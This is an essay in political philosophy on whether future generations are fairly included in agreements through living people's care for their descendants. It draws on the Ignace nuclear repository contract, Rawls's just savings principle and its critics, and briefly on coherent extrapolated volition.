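# Including future people indirectly through living people's concern for descendants

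## Why future people have no seat, and the reply that living people care about them

Many agreements, laws and public projects affect people who are not yet born. Those people cannot vote, bargain or object, so it is hard to see how an agreement could be fair to them. One long-standing answer is that they need no part in it, because the living people who make the agreement care about their descendants and will look after them. Philosophers have used this answer in social contract theory, which works out principles of justice by asking what people would agree to. It also appears in proposals about whose wishes a very powerful artificial intelligence should serve.

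### A contract that runs to 2174

On March 18, 2024, the Township of Ignace, a small town in northwestern Ontario, signed a contract with the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which Canada's nuclear electricity producers set up to deal with their used fuel. NWMO wants to bury the fuel deep underground near the town. The contract, NWMO and Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement*, has only these two parties, and the payments to the Township total about $170 million in 2025 dollars. The Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement Summary* (2024) schedules burial from 2043 to 2104, followed by 70 years of monitoring. The contract ends when the monitoring does, in 2174 if the schedule holds.

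The Township's commitment to host the site depended on a test of local opinion. Anyone aged 16 or over who lived or owned property in Ignace could take part, and 640 people voted in April 2024. *Ignace Willingness Study Final Report* (2024), by the consultants With Chéla Inc., records 495 votes for remaining under consideration, 133 against and 12 abstentions. The repository is still a proposal, and federal public comment on whether to designate it a project of national interest runs until January 15, 2027, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026).

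A woman born in Ignace in 2100 will be 74 when the contract runs out. The contract binds the Township and its legal successors, and it affects her because she lives there. Her council can ask for different terms, but no change is valid unless NWMO also signs it. If NWMO ends the contract early on grounds the contract allows, the Township gives up all present and future claims against NWMO over the project. The 2024 council accepted this waiver on behalf of every later council.

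People born after 2174 will inherit the fuel but no contract. Finland's regulator assessed the safety of a similar repository, Onkalo, over at least 100,000 years and as long as a million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). Canada's plan lists retrievability among its features, so later generations may have some power to undo what this one does, though they will have had no say in whether to do it.

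Some voters on both sides were concerned about their descendants, though nobody cast a ballot on a descendant's behalf. The consultants interviewed 72 residents who volunteered to explain their choice, and several spoke of people who would come after them. One supporter, too old to expect to see the repository, said that "my grandchildren and my great grandchildren will probably profit from it." An opponent thought the adults' decisions "could really ruin Ignace and ruin our children's way of survival."

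### Parties, seats and agreements that nobody signs

The legal parties to the Ignace contract are two corporations, but philosophers need a wider notion. Here, a *party* is someone whose interests or wishes count directly in settling an agreement, so the 640 voters are parties. Each party has a *seat*, either in person or through a representative who speaks only for that party. People without a seat may still count *indirectly*, to the extent that a party cares about them. The great-grandchildren in the interviews counted in this way.

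A *hypothetical agreement* is one that people would reach under conditions a theorist sets. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made cannot oblige anyone. The usual answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, is that a hypothetical agreement is a thought experiment for working out what follows from convictions about fairness that people already hold, and creates no new obligations.

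A woman who will be born in 2100 could not vote in 2024 because she did not exist. Her nonexistence does not exclude her from an imaginary agreement, since nobody actually attends one and the theorist chooses the parties. A theorist who leaves future people out therefore needs to give a reason.

The best-known hypothetical agreement is the *original position* of the American philosopher John Rawls. In it, parties choose the basic principles of justice for their society from a list of candidates. They do so behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they know general facts about economics, psychology and the natural sciences, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or generation. Rawls wanted the veil so that no one could use their social position to bargain for terms that favor them. In John Locke's earlier version of the contract, people know who they are, and propertied men can use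 their advantage to secure political rights only for themselves in the constitution.

Rawls's parties take no interest in one another's interests. Each is like a trustee, who must do the best for the beneficiaries and may not sacrifice them to please another trustee. Rawls had a technical reason for this assumption. If the parties felt a general benevolence, the theorist would have to specify how much, and if they were completely benevolent towards everyone, they would have nothing to negotiate. But the parties are not egoists, because they look after the people and causes they care about as well as themselves. People without a seat can therefore count indirectly. Rawls included future people this way in 1971, when he treated the parties as heads of families who care about the next generation or two.

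*Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In the standard example, from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would have asked for it had they known. You can extrapolate a person's wishes in the same way by imagining that they had heard more of the arguments, or had more self-knowledge and self-control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed that a very advanced AI should do this for humanity and act where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. This proposal is called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

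The veil and CEV treat future people alike, even though the veil takes knowledge away from the parties and CEV gives them more. CEV extends the wishes of everyone now alive, so future people count only if the living, given that added knowledge, would want good things for them.

### Children, future people and people who may never exist

"Future generations" is a loose phrase, and three groups can hide in it.

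Some members of the next generation are already alive, so if they have no seat, the reason can't be that they don't exist yet. A 15-year-old in Ignace had no vote in 2024. The consultants held a family bowling night where children wrote on posters about what they loved in the town and what they wanted to be when they grew up, but chose not to ask them about the repository. Someone could have asked them, and the Township could have lowered the voting age or found a guardian to talk to each child and then speak for her. CEV includes even very young children among the people whose wishes it extends.

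From here on, *future people* means people who are not yet born but will live. Nobody can consult them, so a representative would have to rely on general knowledge of what people need.

*Merely possible people* could have lived but never will, often because of the choice under discussion. The philosopher Tim Meijers (2018) explains in *Justice Between Generations* that each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived at another time or with other partners, somebody else would have been born. Large projects change when people have children and with whom. Several Ignace residents hoped that jobs at the repository would keep young people in town and bring in new families. If they are right, couples will meet in Ignace who would otherwise never have met, and their children will exist because of the project. The children these same men and women would have had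 elsewhere with other partners will never be born.

Because the decision helps determine who will exist, no one can list the future people beforehand and then ask what is best for them. Meijers uses "possible people" more broadly, for anyone who exists in some futures but not in others, and includes most members of later generations. The woman born in 2100 may well be a possible person in this broad sense, but if she is in fact born, she is not a *merely* possible one.

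### The reply as an argument

The reply that living people care about their descendants is often only a passing remark. Writing it out as an argument with four premises shows what it assumes.

1. Some party cares about each person whom the agreement affects.
2. This concern reaches as far into the future as the effects of the agreement do.
3. The concern weighs enough against the parties' other aims.
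4. The concern covers people whose existence depends on the choice.

*Conclusion:* a separate seat for future people would add nothing.

Strictly, the first premise includes the second, since people in the distant future are among those affected, but it helps to distinguish them because they can fail separately. The first can fail within a single generation. If a family moves to Ignace from another province in 2090, they are not grandchildren of the town's 2024 voters, but the premise still requires that some party cared about them. The second premise is about distance. A great-grandchild is three generations away, while the Finnish regulator's shorter period spans 4,000 generations of 25 years each.

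The conclusion supplies the standard for "enough" in the third premise. Concern weighs enough if the parties settle on the terms they would have settled on had future people held their own seats. This requires much more than sincere affection. A voter may love her grandchildren and also want a job, a higher house price and a quiet life, and what matters is how she trades these off when they conflict. A future person with a seat would press her own interests rather than trade them off against a stranger's house price in that way.

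The fourth premise requires an attitude that is harder to describe. A parent's concern is usually for a particular child. Here the parties must take account of people about whom they know only that one decision would bring them into existence and another would not.

The argument also depends on the parties knowing what is good for their descendants. In Ignace, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the burial would be safe, so one side must have been wrong about what its grandchildren needed. Both theoretical devices largely remove this problem, because Rawls's parties know the general findings of science and the extended wishes in CEV are based on the AI's knowledge. Real voters have no such help, so anyone who applies the reply to an actual vote has to add a fifth premise about good judgement.

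### Same result, or all they are entitled to

The conclusion that a seat "would add nothing" can mean two things.

The reply can mean that concern gives the *same result* as a seat. On this reading, it is a prediction that an agreement among only the living would have the same terms as one in which future people were also represented. The four premises are meant to support this prediction, and its strength depends on theirs.

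It can also mean that concern is a *sufficient entitlement*. On this reading, future people are entitled only to be cared about, and nobody has treated them unfairly if the living have given their honest concern its due weight. This is a claim about what people owe one another, not a prediction, so someone could hold it while admitting that seats for future people would change the terms a great deal.

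Meijers quotes Dworkin as writing that our concern for future generations is "not a matter of justice at all". Dworkin thought this concern comes from a sense that human survival and flourishing are sacred, and has nothing to do with the rights of particular people. If he is right, the unborn have no claim of justice to a seat. Meijers also separates duties *to* future people from duties *concerning* them. If I promise a neighbour to water her tomatoes, my duty concerns the tomatoes, but I owe it to her. Similarly, the living might have serious duties concerning the far future and owe all of them to each other.

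The two claims are independent, so an objection can defeat one without affecting the other. If the parents of the 15-year-old in Ignace knew what she wanted and voted exactly as she would have, her own vote would not have changed the outcome. She could still complain that her influence depended on her parents' goodwill, and that a girl nearby with less caring parents had none. If that complaint is fair, she was entitled to more than concern, even though concern gave her the same result. It is less clear whether someone not yet born can make the same complaint, since the girl already existed and could be asked what she wanted.

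Suppose instead that a survey showed that the voters of Ignace cared a great deal about their grandchildren but gave no thought to anyone living in the year 3000. That would be strong evidence against the same-result claim, but no evidence against the view that the people of the year 3000 were never owed a hearing.

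## Rawls's parties as heads of families

Rawls added concern for descendants to fill a gap in his argument. He relied on the veil of ignorance to stop the parties from favoring themselves, which works well enough between rich and poor but not between generations. "The one case where this conclusion fails is that of saving," he wrote in §24 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### Why self-interested parties would save nothing

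In this debate, *saving* means anything a generation gives up so that later ones will have more. Rawls counted factories and machines, as well as the knowledge, culture and skills that just institutions depend on. In *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, Brandstedt (2016) also counts measures against future threats such as climate change.

The parties must agree on a *just savings principle*, a rule for how much each generation must save at each level of wealth. Rawls expected the required rate to be low for poor societies and higher for rich ones. Once a society had secured just institutions, it would only need to maintain them, and net saving could stop.

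This principle competes with Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. A society can't spend the money it invests for its grandchildren on its poorest members now. Rawls thought the difference principle could not settle how much to save. If anything, it would forbid saving, since later generations can do nothing for the first and least fortunate one. Utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, strongly favors saving. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* describes a model from the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the best policy saves at least two thirds of all output for future people. Rawls hoped that a contract would lead to a rate of saving between these extremes.

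As he first set it up, it didn't. The argument runs as follows.

1. Each party wants as large a share as possible of goods such as income and opportunity, and takes no interest in anyone else's interests.
2. The parties are all contemporaries, and they know it. Rawls called this the *present time of entry* interpretation.
3. They do not know which generation they belong to.
4. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and "there is nothing the parties can do to affect it" (§44).
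5. Whatever earlier generations did, the parties keep more for themselves if they save nothing.
6. They therefore agree that nobody has a duty to save for posterity.

Suppose that a generation inherits 100 units of wealth if its predecessors saved and 60 if they didn't, and that saving costs it 10.

| | Earlier generations saved | Earlier generations did not save |
|---|---|---|
| The parties save | 90 | 50 |
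| The parties do not save | 100 | 60 |

Not saving leaves the parties 10 units better off in either column, so it doesn't matter that they don't know which column they are in.

The veil of ignorance works between rich and poor because the parties include both, so a party who proposes low taxes on the rich may turn out to be poor. When the parties choose a rule for saving, they all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which one. A rule that favors people alive now therefore favors all of them, and the people it harms are in later generations, which are not among the parties.

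If every generation reasons like this, each ends up with 60. If they had all saved, every generation after the first would have had 90. Brandstedt compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

### Two repairs that Rawls rejected

In §22, Rawls considered stipulating that the parties already have duties to their immediate descendants, but he refused because his theory was meant to derive all duties from other conditions. If the theory assumed a duty to descendants, the parties' agreement could not explain that duty.

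He could also have given up the assumption that the parties are contemporaries. In a *general assembly*, every generation has representatives in the original position. Rawls conceded in §44 that the veil would then work without any change in the parties' motives, since anyone who voted against saving might belong to a generation that suffered for it. But he thought that an assembly of everyone who will ever live would "stretch fantasy too far" (§24). He wanted the original position to be a viewpoint that anyone can take up at any time by reasoning under its restrictions, and he doubted that people could use such an assembly to guide their intuitions. Brandstedt and Mogensen add a logical difficulty, which is that decisions about saving affect who is born, so the assembly's membership would depend on its own decisions.

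### The heads-of-families assumption

Rawls changed the parties' motives instead. In §22 each party represents a continuing line of people, as a deputy for "a kind of everlasting moral agent or institution". The parties need not consider the line's whole future, but their "goodwill stretches over at least two generations". Rawls suggested thinking of them as heads of families who want their nearest descendants to do well.

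Rawls added that the family picture is optional. He needed each party to care about some people in the next generation, different parties to care about different people, and everyone in the next generation to have someone in the present one who cares about them. This last requirement is the *coverage condition*. It is the first premise of the general reply, that every person affected has some party who cares about them, applied only to the next generation.

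The parties remain rivals under this assumption. A head of family cares about her own grandchildren, not the other parties' grandchildren. Brandstedt points out that some commentators have missed this and thought Rawls no longer assumed that the parties lack interest in one another.

Rawls claimed that with these conditions and the veil, "the whole strand is tied together". He did not spell out the mechanism, but it seems to have two parts. First, each generation's concern overlaps with the next one's, since a woman and her children both care about her grandchildren. Second, the parties choose one savings schedule for the whole of history without knowing their own place in it. A party who wants to provide for her own children therefore has to propose a rule that every generation will follow, which benefits everybody's children. A person six generations later receives her inheritance through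 the five generations in between, even if nobody in the first generation cares about her.

In §44, Rawls describes how the parties would settle on an amount. They imagine themselves as fathers and ask how much they would be willing to set aside for their sons and how much they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers. Suppose a man would happily put aside 5 percent of his income for his son but thinks his father should have put aside 15 percent for him. He has to find one figure that he could accept both as giver and as receiver. That figure is the fair rate for his society's stage of development, and the figures for all stages together make up the just savings principle. Rawls thought that if everyone followed it, no generation could complain of any other, however distant.

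Only the 5 percent in this example comes from affection. The man claims the 15 percent on his own behalf, and he could do so without caring about his son at all. But the first generation would not save without affection, because it gains nothing from the arrangement. Rawls relied on its love for the second generation to get saving started.

### Caring about the near without favoring it

In §45, Rawls rejected *pure time preference*, the practice of giving people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. A planner may give less weight to a distant benefit because it is uncertain, but not because of its date. Rawls argued that if people living now can discount the welfare of later people, later people can equally well discount the welfare of those living now, and there is no reason to adopt the first discount over the second. Parties who might belong to any period would refuse both.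 He called pure time preference unjust when a whole society adopts it, because the living would be exploiting their position in time.

Yet his heads of families seem to have such a preference for nearer generations, since they care about the next generation or two and need not care about the tenth. The two passages are formally consistent, because §45 restricts the principle the parties choose and §22 describes only their motives for choosing it. Under the resulting savings schedule, generations at the same level of wealth must save at the same rate, whenever they live.

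The parties' motives still affect what goes into the schedule. An investment might require a small sacrifice from each generation and bring benefits only five generations later. Fathers would not make it for their sons' sake, and sons would have no reason to claim it from their fathers, because no pair of neighboring generations gains from it. Parties who gave equal weight to all periods might well include it. So Rawls's principle can favor the near future in its effects even if its wording is neutral.

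Rawls trusted real voters less. He accepted in §45 that an elected government may not override the public's decision about how much to save, but he denied that the decision was sacrosanct and thought that the absence of future generations "makes it all the more open to question". He thought citizens could oppose a sufficiently unjust decision by civil disobedience. By that standard, the 2024 vote in Ignace could be democratic and still wrong the town's descendants.

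### Objections to resting justice on affection

Jane English, a philosopher who had studied with Rawls at Harvard, criticized the assumption in *Justice Between Generations* (1977). Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, quotes her complaint that Rawls's solution was "being built into the premises of the theory" when the theory ought to have justified it. The parties provide for the next generation because Rawls assumes that they want to. He had refused to start from a duty to descendants because duties were what he had to explain, and it is hard to see why starting from a convenient affection is much better. The assumption also fits badly with the next paragraph of §22, where Rawls writes that a conception of justice should not presuppose "extensive ties of natural sentiment".

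Rawls had some defense against the charge that the assumption is ad hoc. He was open about designing the original position "so that we get the desired solution" (§24), and said in §44 that he had already used ties between generations in his argument for equal liberty. But the design persuades only if each feature looks like a reasonable condition on a fair choice. Hiding the parties' social class is clearly such a condition. Loving one's own children is common and admirable, but it isn't obviously part of what makes a choice fair.

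English also asked how much the heads of families care. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her wondering whether they would starve to put their children through college or just drive a Datsun instead of a Buick. Rawls thought that nobody could yet define an exact rate of saving, and he wanted only to rule out extremes. Still, English's two examples involve very different sacrifices, and Rawls's assumption, as he stated it, is compatible with either.

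English also pointed out that some adults have no children and some children have nobody to save for them. Rawls could reply that a childless aunt can care about her niece, since he never required the parties to be parents. The coverage condition stipulates that no children are left without someone who cares about them. But English wanted a reason why people in general should save for future people in general, and a stipulation doesn't provide one. Susan Okin later objected to using heads of families as the parties, because they speak for households whose members may have conflicting interests.

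Other critics thought affection was the wrong kind of foundation, however Rawls filled in the details. D. Clayton Hubin's *Justice and Future Generations* (1976) proposed a milder version, in which the parties know only that people generally care about their offspring. Brandstedt, citing the political philosopher Brian Barry, objects that even this version ties justice too closely to the limits of care, because a person nobody cared about would have no claims.

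It is less certain that Barry himself opposed the appeal to sentiment. Pontin (2019), in *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle*, reports that Barry thought Rawls had been right to appeal to sentiment rather than to a contract. Barry's later theory fits Brandstedt's account better. Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, starts from the fundamental equality of persons and holds that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they are not responsible for. It follows that leaving people a planet with fewer opportunities is unjust, regardless of how anyone feels about them.

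A defender of Rawls can answer that the affection belongs to imaginary parties, while the principle binds real people whatever they feel. A man who dislikes children has the same duty to save as everyone else. This is a good answer to the worry that callous people would escape their duties. But it doesn't address the limits of care, because the content of the principle still depends on how far and how strongly the parties care, and Rawls modeled them on ordinary families.

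In *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, Paden defends the savings principle by appealing to the parties' sense of justice, which would avoid relying on family feeling. But a sense of justice can move the parties to save only if they already know that justice requires saving, which is what they are trying to work out.

David Heyd drew a more modest conclusion in *A Value or an Obligation?* (2009). As Brandstedt reports it, people should perhaps be content to say that maintaining just background institutions is valuable. Saving would then be well worth doing, but the living would not owe it to future people. This resembles the *sufficient entitlement* reading of the reply, on which the living owe future people only concern. English's complaints are much weaker on that reading, because the parties' affection no longer has to generate a full set of duties. But Rawls would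 have had to give up his claim in §44 that people in different generations have duties to one another just as contemporaries do. Brandstedt thinks Heyd may be right about a contract between generations, but that a decision to save nothing could still be unfair among the living.

Brandstedt's own objection starts from the purpose of the original position, which is to model fair reasoning among citizens. A fault in the model should therefore correspond to some fault in a society. If Rawls fixes the model by adding affection for descendants, the corresponding fault must be that people lack such affection. But most people care a great deal about their children and are still leaving them climate change. Brandstedt concludes that lack of care is probably not the problem, and that adding care to the model is unlikely to solve it.

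Rawls's text suggests a partial answer in §45, where he observes that saving for the future has many features of a public good, so people may hold back because they can't count on others to contribute. A mother who gives up flying makes no noticeable difference to the climate her daughter will live in, however much she loves her. The parties in the original position avoid this difficulty because they choose one rule for everybody and can assume that everybody will comply. Climate change is therefore strong evidence that affection alone does not protect descendants in ordinary politics, but weaker evidence about what affectionate people would choose if they could bind everyone at once. It is still some evidence about that choice, since voters can support binding rules, and love for their children has not yet led them to support enough of them.

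### Wanting earlier generations to have saved

Rawls eventually stopped treating the parties as heads of families, and according to Picchio he later called this first solution "defective". In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), the parties are still contemporaries, but they again have no special concern for their descendants. They may now agree only to a savings principle that they "must want all previous generations to have followed". They ask what fraction of society's output they would be willing to save at each level of wealth if every earlier generation had followed the same schedule. Rawls credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and added that English had arrived at it independently.

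Some of this was already in the 1971 edition, where the parties of §44 decide how much to save on the assumption that all other generations save at the same rates. Rawls did not then use this assumption to solve the savings problem. Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* quotes the 1999 revised edition, in which the other generations "have saved, or will save" by the same criterion.

In the earlier example, the parties did best, with 100 units, when their ancestors saved and they did not. They can no longer choose that combination, because they must want their ancestors to have followed whatever rule they adopt for themselves. They now get 90 units if every generation saves and 60 if none does. A party who cares only about herself will therefore choose saving. Her descendants receive their inheritance as a side effect, although they are not among the parties and no party cares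 about them.

Pontin notes that the principle still applies if earlier generations squandered what they had, and that people now living may even have to save more to make up for it. Barry disliked this appeal to earlier generations, and Pontin quotes him as calling it "absurd" to speak of just or unjust relations with people whom nobody can now make better off. But Rawls used earlier generations to test a rule, much as a person might ask whether she would want others to have treated her as she is about to treat them. He wasn't proposing that the living owe anything to the dead. Pontin prefers the revised principle partly because past people are easier to identify than future ones, whose needs and technology we can only guess at.

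Brandstedt has three doubts about the new criterion. One is that it requires the parties to want earlier generations to have saved at a certain rate. The parties could be consistent without this desire, since a person could consistently want nothing from her ancestors and leave nothing to her descendants. Standard decision theory leaves people free to want what they like, so a rule of rationality that prescribes a desire is controversial.

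He also suspects that the criterion is as ad hoc as the affection it replaced. Rawls's other constraints on principles are very general, such as that they must not contain proper names and that everyone must be able to know them. This one seems to serve only to solve the savings problem. The philosopher Daniel Attas tried to derive it from Rawls's requirement that a principle must not defeat itself when everyone acts on it. But a rule of saving nothing meets that requirement, because every generation could follow it without contradiction.

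Brandstedt's remaining doubt is about what the original position is supposed to represent. In Rawls's later work, it models a certain kind of citizen as well as a fair choice. The new criterion gives the intuitively right answer but doesn't explain what about such citizens gives them a stake in the future. Brandstedt would fill this gap by counting the continuation of what people value among the goods that every party wants.

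Mogensen thinks that the criterion can be derived from the parties' self-interest, which would answer the complaint about prescribing a desire. The argument for saving nothing relies on *causal decision theory*, on which people should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. The parties can't affect whether their ancestors saved, so they ignore it. On *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the option they would be gladdest to learn they will choose. Rawls assumes that all generations comply with the just savings principle, whichever one it is, so the parties' choice of principle is evidence about what their ancestors did. Choosing to save is better news, because it indicates that they have inherited 100 units and will keep 90, whereas choosing not to save indicates that they have inherited only 60.

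This interpretation also explains why English and Brandstedt disagree. English held that self-interested parties would save as long as they assumed that other generations were following just principles. Brandstedt replies that Rawls made that assumption from the start and still ran into the savings problem. English is right if the parties treat their choice as evidence about the past, and Brandstedt is right if they consider only its effects.

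Mogensen argues that the evidential approach is not a special exception for future generations, because Rawls already needs it elsewhere. Each party ignores the possibility of disagreement because everyone behind the veil reasons alike, which amounts to treating her own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. That is a good point in its favor. But Rawls wanted his theory to rest on weak and widely shared assumptions, and this approach replaces the assumption that people love their children with a view of rational choice that philosophers still dispute.

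The 1971 version also had one advantage over the new criterion. The parties might turn out to be the first generation to save, inheriting no savings from their ancestors. In Picchio's illustration, every generation has a wealth of 2 if nobody saves. With saving, the first generation has 1, the second has 3, and all later ones have 5. Heads of families in the first generation would accept the loss for their children's sake. Self-interested parties who wanted to guard against the worst case would refuse to save.

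Picchio replies that the parties should aim for the best case. They can't estimate the odds of being the first generation, they stand to gain a great deal if they aren't, and the loss if they are is bearable because the schedule requires little of poor societies. This is reasonable if the loss is bearable, but for people near starvation even a small sacrifice may not be. English's earlier proposal put members of different generations into the original position and required only slow saving. She thought that a society starting at subsistence might never have a duty of justice to begin saving, and that this was the correct result.

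## Provision for the future as something living people owe one another

Rawls and English both looked for a duty that each generation owes to the next. Several other philosophers argue instead that living people owe it to each other to provide for the future, because so many of them have a stake in how it goes. If they are right, justice can protect future people without representing them, since everyone with a claim is alive now and already represented.

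This is a stronger defense of indirect inclusion than an appeal to family feeling, because even someone who cares nothing about the future owes a duty to provide for it to living people who do care.

### Duties to people and duties regarding them

A duty *regarding* something, like the duty to water a neighbor's tomatoes, need not be owed to it. In *Justice and Future Generations*, D. Clayton Hubin discusses the idea that we have an obligation to dead authors to interpret them as plausibly as their words allow. He takes this as shorthand for a duty regarding their works, and he thinks talk of obligations to posterity is likewise shorthand for duties regarding posterity. People usually acquire claims on one another by making agreements or exchanging benefits, and people whose lives never overlap can do neither. Hubin also finds it very hard to make sense of owing something now to someone who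 isn't yet a person.

Brandstedt suggests a further reason. If a policy is unfair to someone because that person has reason not to accept it, then it can't be unfair to people who don't exist yet, since they can't accept or reject anything. This seems too quick, because we can still ask what a woman born in 2100 would have reason to reject. But even someone who thinks future people have claims may want to know how much the living would have to provide for the future if those claims were set aside.

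It matters who holds the claim, because the holder can insist on it, complain when someone ignores it and usually waive it. If only living people hold claims about the future, they can also release one another from the duty to provide for it.

### Insuring against turning out to be a parent

Hubin wanted Rawls's parties to save without any built-in affection for their descendants. He disliked Rawls's making them heads of families, partly because he saw no principled reason to let them love their families but not their churches or clubs, or to extend that love to two generations but not three.

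His own parties know which generation they belong to, including how developed their society is and what natural resources it has left. They don't know whether they have children or love anyone. They do know, as a general fact, that people in their society usually care about their children so much that they partly identify the children's interests with their own.

Each party then reasons as if buying insurance. If she agrees to a rule of saving for the next generation and turns out to be childless, or indifferent to her children, she loses a little income. If she rejects the rule and turns out to be a devoted parent, her extra income will be what Hubin calls "a small and bitter compensation" for knowing that her children will live in a barren world. Hubin gives no figures, but suppose saving costs 10 units and a devoted parent would count her children's ruin as a loss of 100. Saving is then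 worthwhile whenever her chance of being such a parent is above one in ten, and in most societies the chance is surely far higher.

The resulting rule requires people to treat the next generation's interests as if they were those of people now alive, unless this would cause severe hardship. Hubin makes this exception part of the rule because parties who foresaw severe hardship would not have agreed to save. He adds that people who would face such hardship may have a duty of beneficence not to have children.

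The parties' motives are entirely selfish, but the rule binds everyone, including the childless. A bachelor who uses up the groundwater treats the parents around him unjustly. Hubin relies only on an empirical claim about one society at one time, which researchers could test. But the duty then depends on that claim being true, and he accepts that if people had no concern for even the next generation, they would have no duty of justice regarding it.

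Hubin gives two reasons against concluding that the parties should save for all later generations on the grounds that parents care about their children, who will care about their own children, and so on. Nobody can guarantee that later people will feel about their offspring as people do now. More importantly, the parties insure only concerns they may actually turn out to have, and people do not seem to identify with descendants many generations away. Repeating the argument for each generation might show that people *ought* to care about these descendants, but a self-interested party has no reason to insure a concern that she merely ought to have.

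So the parties agree to save only for "the next generation or two". Hubin thinks the same limit applies to Rawls's heads of families, who could do their best for their children and grandchildren and stop there. The limit is easy to miss with factories and machines, because each generation passes on a share of its capital and the total grows. It is easier to see with natural resources, because a society could leave its grandchildren plenty of oil and their grandchildren none without breaking the rule.

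For generations further off, Hubin relies on a duty of beneficence, a duty to promote the conditions of future happiness where people can expect there to be future generations. Neglecting this duty is normally wrong but need not be unjust. It therefore gives those generations much weaker protection, since Hubin and the readers he addresses believe that beneficence generally gives way to justice. Nearly all of the 100,000 years over which Finland's regulator assessed its repository would fall under this weaker duty. Even so, Hubin thinks the rule for the next generation or two would radically change how people live if they followed it.

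### Sharing the manna

In *Liberal justice, future people, and natural resource conservation* (2010), Joseph Mazor bases his argument on fair shares instead of parental feeling. He considers two overlapping generations and *manna*, an imaginary resource that people can turn into whatever they need.

In a hypothetical example, eleven adults, generation 1, have 220 units of manna. Each looks after 20 units, and no more will ever arrive. Eleven members of generation 2 will be born while all the adults are alive, and everyone will then be entitled to 10 units. Each adult therefore has to save 10 units for the newcomers. If one adult eats all 20 of his, the newcomers are still entitled to 110 units in total, so the other ten adults must each give up 11 units and keep only 9.

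The ten can object before any children are born. The greedy adult has made the ten's own duty heavier, so they can insist now that he set aside his share. Mazor grants that future people do not yet have rights. The argument works whoever the newcomers turn out to be, which matters because the adults' choices may well affect which children they have.

The duty carries forward because generation 2 will live alongside generation 3, whose members will in turn have claims on generation 2. If generation 1 leaves too little, some members of generation 2 will have to give up more than their share to meet those claims.

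Benjamin Sachs objected in 2013. Mazor (2013), in *Harms, wrongs, and indirect natural resource conservation obligations*, sets out the objection before replying to it:

1. A person who uses too much increases other people's obligation to conserve.
2. They can insist that he do his fair share only if he has wronged them.
3. He has wronged them only if he has harmed them.
4. People do not take the obligation to conserve seriously, and those who don't make up for his overuse lose nothing by it.
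5. So he has not harmed them, and they can't insist.

The third step is doubtful. Suppose two nurses share a night shift and one goes home early. The other can do both jobs or leave too. If she leaves, she loses nothing from her colleague's absence, but she still has a complaint against him because he left her to choose between doing his job and abandoning the patients. The fourth step also oddly implies that people's claims on one another to conserve weaken as more of them stop conserving.

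Sachs's objection is weaker where some people are conscientious. Anyone who makes up for the overuse is made worse off by doing so, and can complain of harm even by Sachs's standard. But in a society where nobody makes up for it, no one would have a claim by that standard, even though future people most need protection in such a society.

### A chain of obligations

The nurse's complaint rests on a principle that Richard Howarth had already used in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992), that it is wrong to put others in a position where they can't fulfill their moral obligations to third parties. Howarth was answering Thomas Schwartz, who had argued in 1978 that people now living owe very little to distant generations. Policies on fuel and transport, for example, affect who is born, so the people of a poor future would not have existed under better policies. Schwartz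 thought that if their lives are worth living, the worse policies have not harmed them. But he left room for an indirect obligation to conserve resources.

Howarth's reply begins with children who already exist. His other main premise is that justice requires equal shares among contemporaries who would benefit similarly from them. He counts parents and their infants as contemporaries. He tests both premises on a society that lives on corn, where the adults eat some of the stock and plant the rest. The planted corn grows at rate *n* before the next generation takes over. If the stock is *S* and the adults eat *c*, their children inherit (1 + *n*)(*S* − *c*). The most that every generation can eat forever is *nS*/(1 + *n*).

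Suppose a stock of 120 units of corn doubles in each generation, so that *n* is 1, and a life is worth living with 30 units. Every generation can then have 60. But suppose the first adults care only about being fair to their own infants and leaving no later generation with less than 30.

| | First adults | Their children | All later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adults are fair only to their own children | 70 | 70 | 30 |
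| Their children then share equally with everyone after them | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone shares equally from the start | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Howarth's principle forbids what the adults in the top row do, even though they seem to have treated their children as equals. When those children grow up, they will have infants with the same claim to equal treatment, and they can meet that claim only by eating less than their parents did. The first adults have therefore left them to choose between a lower standard of living and an injustice to their own children.

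Delaying the fall in consumption doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a generation eats more than 60 and the fall comes only after ten generations. The tenth must cut back to be fair to the eleventh, so the ninth should have left it more, and so on back to the start. Only the bottom row satisfies both premises. Howarth later relaxes the demand for strict equality to allow any path on which consumption never falls, because parents may choose to sacrifice so that their children live better than they did.

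This chain continues where Hubin's stops, because it passes on obligations instead of feelings. Even if a man cares nothing for his grandchildren, his daughter will owe them something, and he wrongs *her* if he makes that obligation harder to meet.

Howarth's argument reaches further, but it relies on the strong moral premise that parents and children are entitled to equal lifetime consumption. Many people who accept that parents must provide for their children would deny this. The corn society is also an unusually easy case, because every generation can protect the next by eating less. Suppose instead that a buried canister will start to leak in 5,000 years and that nobody in between can find or repair it. The last parents before the leak can do nothing to protect their children. If people can't have obligations that they are unable to meet, as many philosophers believe, those parents have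 no obligation to stop the leak. In that case no earlier generation has kept them from fulfilling an obligation, so the chain of obligations doesn't extend back to the people who buried the canister. To avoid this conclusion, Howarth would have to say that parents can owe their children a protection that they have no power to give.

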